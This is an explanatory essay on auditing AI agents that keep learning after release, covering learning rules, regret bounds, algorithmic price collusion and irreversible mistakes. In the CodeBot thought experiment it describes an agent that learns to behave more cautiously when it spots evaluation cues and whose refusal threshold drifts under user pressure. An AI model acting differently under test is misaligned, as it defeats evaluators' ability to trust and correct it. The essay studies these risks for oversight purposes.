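# Auditing how an AI agent learns instead of what it currently does

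## Agents that keep learning, and what an auditor can examine

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes what follows, and acts again. It may set prices for a shop, match drivers with passengers, or suggest code that a programmer accepts or rejects. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve their actions from rewards, developers have mostly trained such agents and then released them with learning switched off. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this the train-then-fix paradigm. TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself, competed with learning switched off, as did AlphaGo when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

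Some agents keep learning after release. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching system that updates itself from the outcomes of its own matches, and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab gets a newly trained model about every two hours. Continued learning has commercial value because a frozen agent gets worse at its job as the world changes. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft's system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

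An agent that keeps learning after release is harder to oversee. The overseer, who may be its developer, an outside auditor or a regulator, normally tests how the agent behaves and certifies the results. If the behaviour then changes, the certificate no longer describes the agent people are using. One possible solution is to examine the procedure by which the agent changes, and to rely on whatever one can prove about that procedure.

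### The parts of a learning agent

A *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, that an agent uses at a given moment. A *learning rule* is the procedure that turns the agent's current state and its new experience into its next policy. A *transcript* is the log of one deployment, containing the actions taken, their probabilities if recorded, and the outcomes.

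Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, use a notation that ties these together, slightly simplified here. Let $z_t$ be the agent's internal state at step $t$, that is, everything it carries forward from the past: earlier messages, stored notes, the numerical weights of its neural network. Given an input $x_t$, the agent draws an output $y_t$ from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_t, x_t)$. Its surroundings return some feedback $r_t$. An update function $U$ then produces the next state:

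$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t).$$

The policy at step $t$ is $p(\cdot \mid z_t, \cdot)$, the way the agent would respond to any input while its state is $z_t$. A frozen agent's state stays at $z_0$, so the same input always produces the same distribution of outputs. When an agent keeps learning, that distribution can change over time, and two copies that were identical at release come to respond differently as they interact with different users.

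*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) defines a learning rule as a function from the whole history of interaction to a distribution over policies, without referring to an internal state. The two definitions agree because the starting state and the history together determine $z_t$, or its probabilities if the updates involve chance.

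An agent built on a language model can store what it learns in three places: the context window, an external store, and the model's weights. The context window holds the text of the current session. The model reads its earlier exchanges there and responds differently because of them, but the effect disappears when the session ends. The agent can write to an external store, such as a memory file, in one session and read from it in another. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* adds two more components that can receive lasting updates, the agent's tools and its scaffold (the ordinary software that wraps the model and controls when it is called).

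Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a publication of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights, because a developer can delete a harmful document from a store but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a network. That is a good reason to worry more about weights, but not a good reason for an auditor to ignore other changes, since a changed memory file can also change what the agent does. A wider definition of learning that includes these changes is therefore more useful for auditing.

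### A learning rule worked by hand

Multiplicative weights is a very simple learning rule with a theorem attached. According to Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, researchers in machine learning, optimization and game theory discovered it again and again. The version below comes from Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*:

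1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, look up the loss, between 0 and 1, that each action would have brought. Multiply each action's weight by $\beta^{\text{loss}}$, where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

For example, a goalkeeper program facing penalty kicks can dive left or right (all directions here are from the goalkeeper's view). A dive to the wrong side has a loss of 1, and a dive to the correct side has a loss of 0. With $\beta = 1/2$, each kick halves the weight of whichever dive would have missed it. The kicker shoots right twice and then switches to the left.

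| Round | Probability of diving left / right | Kick | Weights afterwards, left / right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | right | 1/2, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | right | 1/4, 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/5, 4/5 | left | 1/4, 1/2 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 1/3, 2/3 | left | 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/2, 1/2 | | | |

The program becomes more likely to dive right until round 3, when the kicker switches sides, and is back to its initial even split by round 5. If the kicker shot right all four times, the weights would end at 1/16 and 1, and the program would dive right in round 5 with probability 16/17. The same rule and starting weights can therefore produce an even split or a near-certain dive to one side, depending on what the kicker does.

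Under this rule, the probability of diving right is $2^d/(1+2^d)$, where $d$ is the number of kicks to the right so far minus the number to the left. Someone who knows the rule can compute the current policy exactly if they have seen the kicks, but can say very little about it if they haven't.

Over the four rounds in the table, the program's expected losses add up to 2.3. A goalkeeper who always dived left, or always dived right, would have lost 2. The difference of 0.3 is the program's *external regret*, which is how much better it would have done with the single best fixed action in hindsight. Freund and Schapire proved that if the designer tunes $\beta$ to the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Their proof assumes nothing about how the opponent plays, so the kicker may even know the goalkeeper's current probabilities before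 each shot. An auditor can therefore apply this result to the program's whole future without knowing which policy it will be using at any point.

### Why a test result goes out of date

A *policy audit* examines the policy at one moment. An auditor who examined the goalkeeper before round 1 would correctly report that it dives left half the time. By round 3 it dives left only one time in five, so the report is no longer accurate.

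Barez illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In the ordinary life cycle, its developer trains it, freezes the weights, has it evaluated and deploys it, so users talk to the same model that the evaluators tested. The developer may later collect feedback and train a second version, which is also evaluated. In the continual life cycle, the weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, the evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives a little help, with warnings, in exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes code that is secure by default. CodeBot passes and is released. Barez then imagines three ways in which these results go out of date over the next six months.

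- CodeBot works with security researchers who have legitimate reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and it gets better at exploiting them. The capability result is now too low.
- Users push back when it refuses. Most of them are honest and merely annoyed, so giving in usually leaves a satisfied user, and over thousands of exchanges the threshold for refusing moves. Nobody attacked it.
- It picks up the marks of an evaluation, such as formal wording and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously when they are present. New tests then measure its conduct under test, which differs from its conduct elsewhere.

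Barez points out that the evaluators report on a model M, but the agent keeps learning, so users get M′, then M″, and so on.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it shows that these failures are possible but not how quickly they would occur. In January 2026, Barez also thought that weight-level learning at scale was still some way off for the most capable models. But the argument applies to any agent whose state changes, including agents that update memory files today. The problem also affects alignment. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many techniques for aligning models, like those for testing them, assume a single static base model.

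Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing again after every update would be ideal but is infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and separately for each user. They would therefore rather elicit and forecast whole trajectories of behaviour. Barez adds that a system which learns from everything will also learn from its tests. An evaluator can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent with learning switched off, but the results describe the agent only at the moment it was copied and soon go out of date, as other test results do.

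Behdin and colleagues reject the option of avoiding the problem by releasing only frozen agents. They argue that prices, users, machinery and rules all change, so a fixed policy also decays unless people step in to retrain it. This is a fair argument for letting some agents learn, but it doesn't help the auditor much. When the world changes around a frozen agent, the policy the auditor examined is still in use, and new tests can add to the old ones. Once a learning agent has changed its policy, the old tests describe a policy that is no longer in use.

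### Policy, rule and transcript

If the current policy is a poor thing to certify, an overseer can instead conduct a *rule audit*, which examines the learning rule and its proven guarantees, or a *transcript audit*, which examines the record of one run.

Competition regulators have had to consider these choices early because sellers increasingly leave prices to learning algorithms, which might settle on prices above the competitive level without any human agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) review the options in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. A regulator could read the source code, but this is expensive, may expose trade secrets and, for an algorithm based on a deep neural network, gives little information about behaviour. A regulator could also run the algorithm on simulated market data. But it could try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, real markets may produce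 inputs that the simulations did not, and a seller could hide the collusive behaviour from the test. They give the example of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. They also cite Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove their absence.

The complaint about source code conflates a trained network with the procedure that trains it. The network is hard to read, but the procedure may be short and easy to follow, as the three steps of multiplicative weights are. An auditor can sometimes understand a learning rule completely without knowing what policy it has produced.

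Hartline and colleagues propose auditing a transcript of what the algorithm does. Their regulator asks each seller to log data while the algorithm is in service, then uses a statistical test to check whether the prices come close to the best the seller could have done under the conditions it faced. Sellers don't have to share source code, and the test applies to each seller alone, whatever its rivals are doing. A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), drops the requirement that the algorithm give every possible price some chance of use. It also shows that an algorithm can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are.

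A transcript is evidence of what happened, which neither of the other objects can provide, but it doesn't establish what the agent will do in the future. Suppose the goalkeeper's log shows the probabilities in the table above. They match multiplicative weights with $\beta = 1/2$, but they equally match a program that follows multiplicative weights except that it stops diving after three kicks in a row to the same side. The kicker in the table never shot to the same side three times in a row, so an auditor can't tell from the log which program the goalkeeper is running.

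### A learning rule is also a fixed policy

Formally, "fixed" and "learning" agents are the same kind of object. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and remark that such a function is a policy that takes the entire past as its input. In the goalkeeper program, for example, the formula $2^d/(1+2^d)$ stays fixed while $d$ changes.

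Abel and colleagues say that describing an agent as learning requires first choosing a *basis*, a set of simpler agents, and then describing the agent as switching among them. If the basis is all goalkeepers with a constant probability of diving right, the program is a continual learner by their definition, because every kick changes $d$ and moves the program to a different member of the basis, so it never settles. If the basis also includes the program itself, the program has settled from the start, so it is not a continual learner. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that do not contain the agent but whose members can reproduce it through switching, so any agent can be described as a learner.

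A language model with a long context window is an everyday example of an agent that can accurately be described as either fixed or learning. Its weights define a fixed mapping from text to text, but to a user who asks the same question at the start of a session and again two hundred messages later, it has learned something. We can also choose where to draw the agent's boundary. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a learning rule. On that view, a company that updates its "frozen" model every few months is part of a slow learner, and its engineers are part of the learning rule.

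If a learning rule is a fixed policy over histories, an auditor might hope to test that policy by feeding it histories and observing what it does, then certify the result without the certification ever going out of date.

There are too many possible histories to check them all. Suppose CodeBot can make only 100 different suggestions and users can only accept or reject them. One interaction then has 200 possible outcomes, and twenty interactions have $200^{20}$, about $10^{46}$. Real deployments are far longer and have far more varied inputs. Analysis offers no general shortcut either. Abel and colleagues show that it is undecidable whether a given agent will ever settle on a member of a given basis, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. The deployed agent also goes through only one history. Elelimy and colleagues stress that it can't return to an earlier point and try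 again, so all of its past experience is training and it can be tested only on what happens next.

Abel and colleagues answer the charge that their definition is empty by noting that practice narrows the choice of basis. Engineers pick a network of a certain size, and the possible settings of its weights are the natural basis. For auditors, the relevant basis is similarly the set of policies they can examine in a snapshot with the tests and time available. Relative to that basis, CodeBot is a learner, and calling it a fixed function of its history doesn't make that function any easier to inspect.

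The goalkeeper is different because its policy depends only on $d$. Fifty kicks can arrive in $2^{50}$ sequences, more than a quadrillion, but they can lead to only 51 policies. An auditor could list all of them using the learning rule, but not by testing.

### The argument for auditing the rule

A proof can use such structure to establish a guarantee for every history at once. One kind of guarantee, a regret bound, limits how far an agent's total result over a whole run can fall short of some alternative. Another is an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted update preserves. Plain multiplicative weights doesn't keep the goalkeeper's chance of diving left at or above 0.1, since four straight kicks to the right lower it to 1/17. But a designer could add a step that raises any probability below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowers the other to match. The chance would then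 stay at or above 0.1 after any sequence of kicks.

With such a guarantee in hand, an overseer might stop auditing policies and audit the rule once. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The agent really runs the stated rule.
2. The guarantee holds under deployment conditions.
3. The guaranteed property is the one the overseer needs.
4. No learning happens outside the audited rule.

If all four are true, the overseer can count on the guaranteed property throughout the deployment without rechecking the policy after each update.

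Premise 1 is that the running program matches its documentation. If the developer states that the goalkeeper uses multiplicative weights with the extra step, the software on the server has to do that and nothing else.

The conditions in premise 2 are the proof's assumptions. Freund and Schapire's theorem assumes that losses stay between 0 and 1 and that the agent learns after each round the loss that every action would have produced. The goalkeeper learns this by seeing where the ball went. A shop that posts one price observes demand only at that price and has to estimate demand at other prices.

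Premise 3 is about purpose. The evaluators wanted to know whether CodeBot writes malware, but a bound on its regret, measured in accepted suggestions, limits only how many acceptances it forgoes.

Premise 4 is distinct from premise 1 because an agent can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose CodeBot's weights follow the documented learning rule exactly, but CodeBot also keeps a file of notes on what its users like and reads it before every reply. The notes are a second learner, and the proof about the weights does not cover it.

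## What a regret bound promises and what it leaves open

The goalkeeper program ended its four kicks with an external regret of 0.3. A regret bound limits this number in advance. Regret has several definitions, and what an overseer can conclude from a bound depends on which one the theorem uses.

### External regret and its standard bound

Suppose an agent chooses among $K$ actions in each of $T$ rounds. Let $u_t(a)$, between 0 and 1, be the payoff that action $a$ would bring in round $t$, and let $p_t(a)$ be the probability with which the agent plays it. The external regret is

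$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_b p_t(b)\,u_t(b).$$

The first term is the payoff the best single action would have earned, and the second is the agent's expected payoff. A loss is one minus a payoff, so this agrees with the goalkeeper calculation.

A standard bound for multiplicative weights appears in Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*. Write the rule's factor $\beta$ as $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Then, for a constant $\eta$,

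$$R_{\text{ext}} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the cost of learning slowly, since an agent with a small $\eta$ takes a long time to abandon bad actions. The second is the cost of overreacting to events that don't last. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$ makes the two equal and gives

$$R_{\text{ext}} \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}}.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 1,073, or about 0.001 per round. The learning rate is about 0.0043, so an action that fails completely in one round loses 0.4% of its weight.

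Halving the average takes four times as many rounds. The number of actions matters much less. With a million actions instead of ten, the bound rises only to 2,628. Mourtada and Gaïffas note that no algorithm can improve on the growth rate $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ in the worst case.

The constant factor in the bound depends on the proof. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first derives $\sqrt{2T \ln K}$, which is 2,146 in the example. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a bound that comes to 3,035. All three bounds apply to essentially the same rule with slightly different learning rates, so an overseer shouldn't take the larger figures as a sign of a worse agent.

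The bound depends on randomization. Hartline gives a short proof that no deterministic agent can have vanishing regret against every opponent. An opponent who can predict the agent's action assigns a payoff of 0 to that action and 1 to all the others. After $T$ rounds, the agent's total payoff is 0, while some action that it chose in at most half the rounds would have given a total of at least $T/2$.

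The bound also assumes that the agent learns the payoff every action would have had. When it doesn't, as with the shop that posts one price, the usual remedy is to try every action occasionally and divide each observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action. If the shop posts a price one time in twenty, it multiplies that price's result by twenty, which makes the estimates correct on average but noisy. For Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights that works this way, the bound Hartline quotes is about 0.013 per round in the example, nearly twelve times the earlier figure.

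### A thousand failures within the guarantee

Suppose that one of the ten actions pays 1 in every round. Always playing it would earn 1,000,000, so the bound guarantees the agent at least 998,927 in expectation. An agent that earned 0 in 1,072 rounds and 1 in all the others would meet this guarantee, even if the 1,072 failures were consecutive. If the million rounds were spread evenly over a year of service, those failures would last about nine hours.

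The bound covers the worst possible sequence of events, and a rule often does better than its bound. But if the other nine actions in this example always pay 0, multiplicative weights with the tuned learning rate still fails about 537 times in all, and it needs 512 rounds before it is more likely than not to choose the good action. With $\beta = 1/2$, as in the goalkeeper example, it would fail only about four times. However, the worst-case bound for $\beta = 1/2$ over a million rounds is about 86,600, because an opponent can exploit an agent that shifts its choices so quickly.

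Some stronger bounds address these weaknesses. The figure of 1,073 bounds expected regret, so an unlucky run can exceed it. For a bound that holds with 99% probability, the overseer can use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random steps is likely to stray from its expectation. This adds 1,517, for a total of 2,590, which is still only 0.0026 a round.

To limit long runs of failures, a designer can restart the rule every 10,000 rounds. Each block then has its own bound of about 107, which limits the expected failures in that block when some action never fails. The overall guarantee is weaker, though, because the bounds for the hundred blocks add up to about 10,730.

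A risk-sensitive bound gives more weight to the worst rounds. For example, a designer can replace each loss with its square, so that one loss of 1 counts as much as four losses of 1/2. The theorem still applies because the squares also lie between 0 and 1. Squaring helps when failures vary in severity, but changes nothing when every loss is either 0 or 1, since those numbers equal their own squares.

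No such refinement reduces the number of failures to zero. With ten actions, $\sqrt{T \ln K/2}$ is already 1.07 after one round, so a bound of this form can never rule out one complete failure.

### Swap regret and the two-seller market

External regret compares the agent with one fixed action. Swap regret compares it with every consistent way of replacing its actions, such as posting 0.60 each time it posted 0.66 and leaving its other prices alone. If $f$ assigns a replacement to each action, the swap regret is

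$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_a p_t(a)\,\bigl[u_t(f(a)) - u_t(a)\bigr].$$

Replacing every action with the same one is a special case, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

Hartline and colleagues use a market with two sellers to show why the difference matters to a regulator. Seller 1's cost is 0.1 per unit and Seller 2's is 0.2. Each buyer's values for the two products are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither product is worth its price to them. At the equilibrium prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. If they collude on prices of about 0.60 and 0.66, Seller 1's profit per buyer rises from 0.159 to 0.171, and Seller 2's rises from 0.114 to 0.120.

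Now suppose Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned it 0.177. Seller 1 therefore has no external regret, even though it is colluding, because its gains from using private information on the low-value buyers make up for its losses from not competing for the others.

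Swap regret treats the two prices separately. Seller 1's profit per buyer would have been 0.013 higher if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and 0.019 higher if it had charged 0.52 at those times. Its swap regret is positive, so a regulator who measured it would catch the seller.

This example doesn't fully show that external regret is too weak, because Seller 2 has some. It earns about 0.130 per buyer and could earn 0.138 by charging 0.57, so a regulator who measured both sellers' external regret would find a problem. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* has a stronger example, in which neither seller has private information. One seller manipulates the other, and both have vanishing external regret but still charge supra-competitive prices in a constant fraction of the rounds.

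Low swap regret is harder to achieve, but Hartline credits a general method for it to Blum and Mansour. The agent runs one copy of an ordinary no-external-regret learner for each action. The copy for action $a$ learns from every round's payoffs, scaled by the probability that the agent played $a$. The agent sets its own probabilities so that using them to pick a copy, then playing the action that copy selects, gives the same probabilities. Each copy's low external regret limits what the agent could have gained by replacing that copy's action with another. In the example with ten actions and a million rounds, the best bound Hartline gives on this method's swap regret is about 0.0096 a round, nine times the bound on external regret.

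### What an overseer can predict from the bound alone

An overseer who knows only that a regret bound holds can predict that the agent's average payoff will be at least what the best fixed action would have earned, minus the bound. In some games this minimum is an absolute number. Wherever the kicks go, one of the goalkeeper program's two dives is correct at least half the time, so over a million kicks the program dives the wrong way at most 50.06% of the time in expectation. If every available action does badly, the guaranteed minimum is low.

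When every player in a game satisfies a regret bound, the overseer can also predict that their joint play approximates a kind of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by disobeying their signal after seeing it. For example, when a traffic light shows one driver green and the other red, neither gains by disobeying. A *coarse* correlated equilibrium only requires that no driver can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the light, for example by always going. The frequencies of joint play form a correlated equilibrium if no player has swap regret, and a coarse one if no player has external regret. To see why, imagine a mediator who picks a past round at random and privately tells each player the action they took in it. The most a player could gain by disobeying is their average regret.

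Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved an early version of this result for players who forecast each other's moves. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. If each player makes calibrated forecasts and plays a best response to them, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the joint frequencies of their actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In every round where the first player chose some action $x$, $x$ was a best response to the forecast. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the opponent's actual frequencies in those rounds are close to an average of the forecasts. An action that is a best response to several forecasts is also a best response to their average, so the player could not have gained by consistently replacing $x$.

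The prediction is fairly loose. Foster and Vohra also proved that in almost every game, calibrated learning can lead to any correlated equilibrium. The prediction also describes frequencies over the whole run, not the policy a player is using at a particular moment.

Equilibrium results can lead to bounds on welfare, the total payoff of all players. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, cite a result of Roughgarden's about "smooth" games, where the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is no worse than the worst Nash equilibrium (in which players choose independently). A game is smooth if there are numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ with

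$$\sum_i u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \ge \lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(a),$$

where $a^*$ is the outcome with the highest welfare $W$ and $a$ is any other outcome. The left side adds up what each player $i$ would get by switching alone to its part in $a^*$. A player without external regret earns at least that much on average. Adding up the players then shows that average welfare is at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the best possible welfare, minus a small term for any remaining regret.

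*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) cites a result that no-regret bidding in search engines' ad auctions guarantees at least 30% of the best possible welfare. That is a low minimum, and welfare here means the value of the clicks to advertisers, so it excludes any effect on the people who see the ads.

Nekipelov and colleagues instead use low regret to infer a bidder's preferences from its behavior. Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $60. A higher bid would have brought 140 clicks for $120, and a lower one 70 clicks for $36. If the advertiser has no regret about the higher bid, the 40 extra clicks were worth at most $60, so a click is worth at most $1.50. If it has no regret about the lower bid, the last 30 clicks were worth at least the $24 they cost, so a click is worth at least $0.80. If the overseer allows for regret of up to $6 a day,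 the range widens to between $0.60 and $1.65.

The researchers applied this method to data from Microsoft's search auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their inferred values. Some listings had almost no regret, but a large fraction had regret well above zero, which suggests that their bidders were still learning. An overseer therefore can't assume that learners in real markets have already reached low regret.

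A regulator can use the same reasoning to infer a seller's costs, but the result can be misleading. In the two-seller market, the collusive prices of 0.60 and 0.66 are also the equilibrium prices for sellers with costs of about 0.26 and 0.38. A regulator who doesn't know that the true costs are 0.1 and 0.2 would see nothing wrong with the prices.

### Policy regret and opponents who react

External and swap regret both hold the opponents' moves fixed. This makes sense for weather, but a rival shop may respond to a price cut. To allow for such responses, let $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the agent's payoff in round $t$ given everything it has done so far. External regret compares this payoff with $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a)$, as if the rival responded to the agent's real history while the agent secretly played $a$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive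 Adversary*, object that this situation could never occur. They propose policy regret instead:

$$R_{\text{pol}} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t(a, \dots, a) - u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\bigr].$$

The comparison is now with a world in which the agent had played $a$ from the start and the rival had responded to that.

The two kinds of regret can conflict. A small game from the 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues gives the agent these payoffs:

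| | Rival plays $c$ | Rival plays $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays $a$ | 3/4 | 0 |
| Agent plays $b$ | 1 | 0 |

The rival plays $c$ if the agent's last action was $a$, and $d$ if it was $b$. An agent that always plays $a$ earns 3/4 per round. It has no policy regret, since always playing $b$ would earn nothing once the rival responded with $d$. But its external regret is 1/4 per round, because $b$ would earn 1 against the rival's constant $c$. An agent that alternates between $a$ and $b$ averages only 1/2 per round, yet has no external regret, because always playing $b$ against the same moves would also have earned 1/2.

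In a market, $a$ could be a high price, $b$ a price cut, and $d$ the rival's retaliation. The agent without policy regret keeps its price high forever because it expects a price cut to start a price war. Hartline and colleagues regard such outcomes as collusion, so they consider no-policy-regret algorithms a problem in pricing. Policy regret arguably better measures how well the agent serves its owner, but it isn't necessarily a better guarantee for buyers.

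However, low policy regret doesn't prove that sellers are colluding. Arora and colleagues also show that when both players use multiplicative weights, both have low policy regret as well as low external regret. But low policy regret allows collusive outcomes too, which is a problem for a regulator.

Guarantees on policy regret also need an assumption about the rival's memory. Arora and colleagues (2012) imagine a rival who picks one action and, if the agent plays it in the first round, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. With ten actions, the rival can pick one that the agent plays first with probability at least 1/10, so policy regret is at least about 0.1 per round, however long the game lasts. External regret is zero because all actions bring the same loss after the first round.

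If the rival remembers only the last few rounds, the agent can repeat each action for a batch of rounds and learn from the batch's average. With ten actions, a million rounds and a rival who remembers one round, the 2012 paper's method using Exp3 gives a regret bound of about 0.11 per round, about a hundred times the external-regret bound at the start of the section.

### The comparison class and the agent's own payoff

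Premise 3 of the argument for auditing the rule was that the guaranteed property is the one the overseer needs. Even a very small regret may not be what the overseer needs, because regret is relative to a set of alternatives. Suppose a kicker alternates between left and right for a million kicks. A goalkeeper who always dives to the same side is wrong 500,000 times, so any goalkeeper who is wrong 500,000 times has no external regret. But a goalkeeper who alternated in step with the kicker would stop every shot.

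A designer can respond by adding alternatives. Multiplicative weights can choose among strategies, such as "alternate", as easily as among single dives. Going from two alternatives to a thousand raises the bound only from 589 to 1,858. But the agent must track a thousand weights, and someone has to think of the useful strategies in advance.

Another problem is that regret measures only the agent's own payoff. In the two-seller market, Seller 1's regret leaves out the buyers' losses. Including harms to others in the loss that the agent minimizes helps, up to a point.

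Suppose that a service agent loses up to 1 a round in ordinary business terms, but loses $h$, the largest possible loss, if it leaks a customer's data. One of its ten actions never leaks anything and has an ordinary loss of 0.1 a round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. The regret bound grows in proportion to the largest loss, so it is now $1{,}073h$. The agent's total loss is then at most $100{,}000 + 1{,}073h$, and the expected number of leaks is at most

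$$\frac{100{,}000}{h} + 1{,}073.$$

With $h = 1$, the bound allows about 101,000 leaks. With $h = 100$, it allows about 2,070, because better business results can no longer offset many leaks. But no penalty, however large, lowers the guaranteed limit below 1,073. An overseer who can't tolerate a thousand leaks needs a different kind of guarantee, such as a constraint that prevents the agent from choosing the leaking action.

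The remedy also requires someone to measure the harm. A missed sale shows up in the shop's accounts the same day, but a customer may discover a data leak months later or never. The agent learns nothing from harms that nobody records, and a bound on the recorded loss doesn't limit those harms.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The classical theory assumes that an action affects only the payoff in its own round, but many real mistakes have lasting effects. If a shop goes bankrupt in round 10, no price it sets afterward can earn anything, so its external regret stops growing. An overseer who looked only at the average regret would see it fall from then on.

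Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study a related guarantee for reinforcement learners. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the best expected future reward that any policy could obtain after the history $h_t$, and let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be what the agent's own policy obtains. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

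$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

in every environment that a computer could simulate. Both values start from wherever the agent is now. An agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from inside the trap.

The researchers prove that for such an agent, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning no longer able to do anything that could destroy it. This is because an agent that must do well in every possible environment can never stop checking whether some untried course of action is better. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%. The proof assumes that the agent can't reach a state that gives nearly the maximum reward forever,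 since it could then stop exploring and still do well.

Exploration in simpler learners raises a similar concern. In the version of Exp3 that Hartline analyses in detail, an agent with ten actions and a million rounds can expect to try each action, including any disastrous one, at least 2,800 times.

The theorem describes what happens eventually but not when, so it may not matter for a short deployment. It also covers only agents that have to do well in every computable environment. A pricing agent that can only choose prices between $2 and $5 may have no fatal action available. For such an agent, the usual assumption that every mistake is recoverable could be close enough to the truth, but the overseer has to check this separately for the deployment.

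Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. This guarantee is relative to the mentor, not the best possible policy, so an overseer who relies on it has to know how competent and careful the mentor is.

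## Why knowing the rule does not reveal the path of behaviour

A regret bound limits total regret over a whole run, but an overseer may also want to know what the agent will be doing at a particular time, such as the day a large customer starts using it. Knowing the agent's long-run average behaviour may not be enough to predict this. For example, a goalkeeper who dives left all morning and right all afternoon has about the same daily average as one who flips a coin before every kick.

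### Two learners and a spiral

Suppose the kicker now learns with multiplicative weights too. The goalkeeper wants to match the direction of the kick, and the kicker wants to avoid a match. Game theorists call this game matching pennies. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time.

To leave out chance for the moment, let each player see the other's probabilities and update on expected losses. Let $p$ be the probability that the goalkeeper dives right, $q$ the probability that the kicker shoots right, and $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $y = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ their log-odds. Multiplicative weights then becomes

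$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(2q_t - 1), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta(2p_t - 1).$$

With $\beta = 1/2$, as before, $\eta$ is about 0.69. The goalkeeper starts with a slight preference for the right, so the kicker drifts left, the goalkeeper follows, the kicker turns back to the right, and so on. These are the rounds in which the goalkeeper's policy is most extreme:

| Round | Goalkeeper dives right | Kicker shoots right |
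|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 11 | 33% | 52% |
| 21 | 76% | 45% |
| 31 | 13% | 51% |
| 43 | 95% | 49% |

Over the first 42 rounds, the goalkeeper's average probability of diving right is 50.1%, and its external regret is about 0.03 per round. But a policy audit in round 31 would correctly find a strong preference for the left, and an audit in round 43 would correctly find an even stronger preference for the right.

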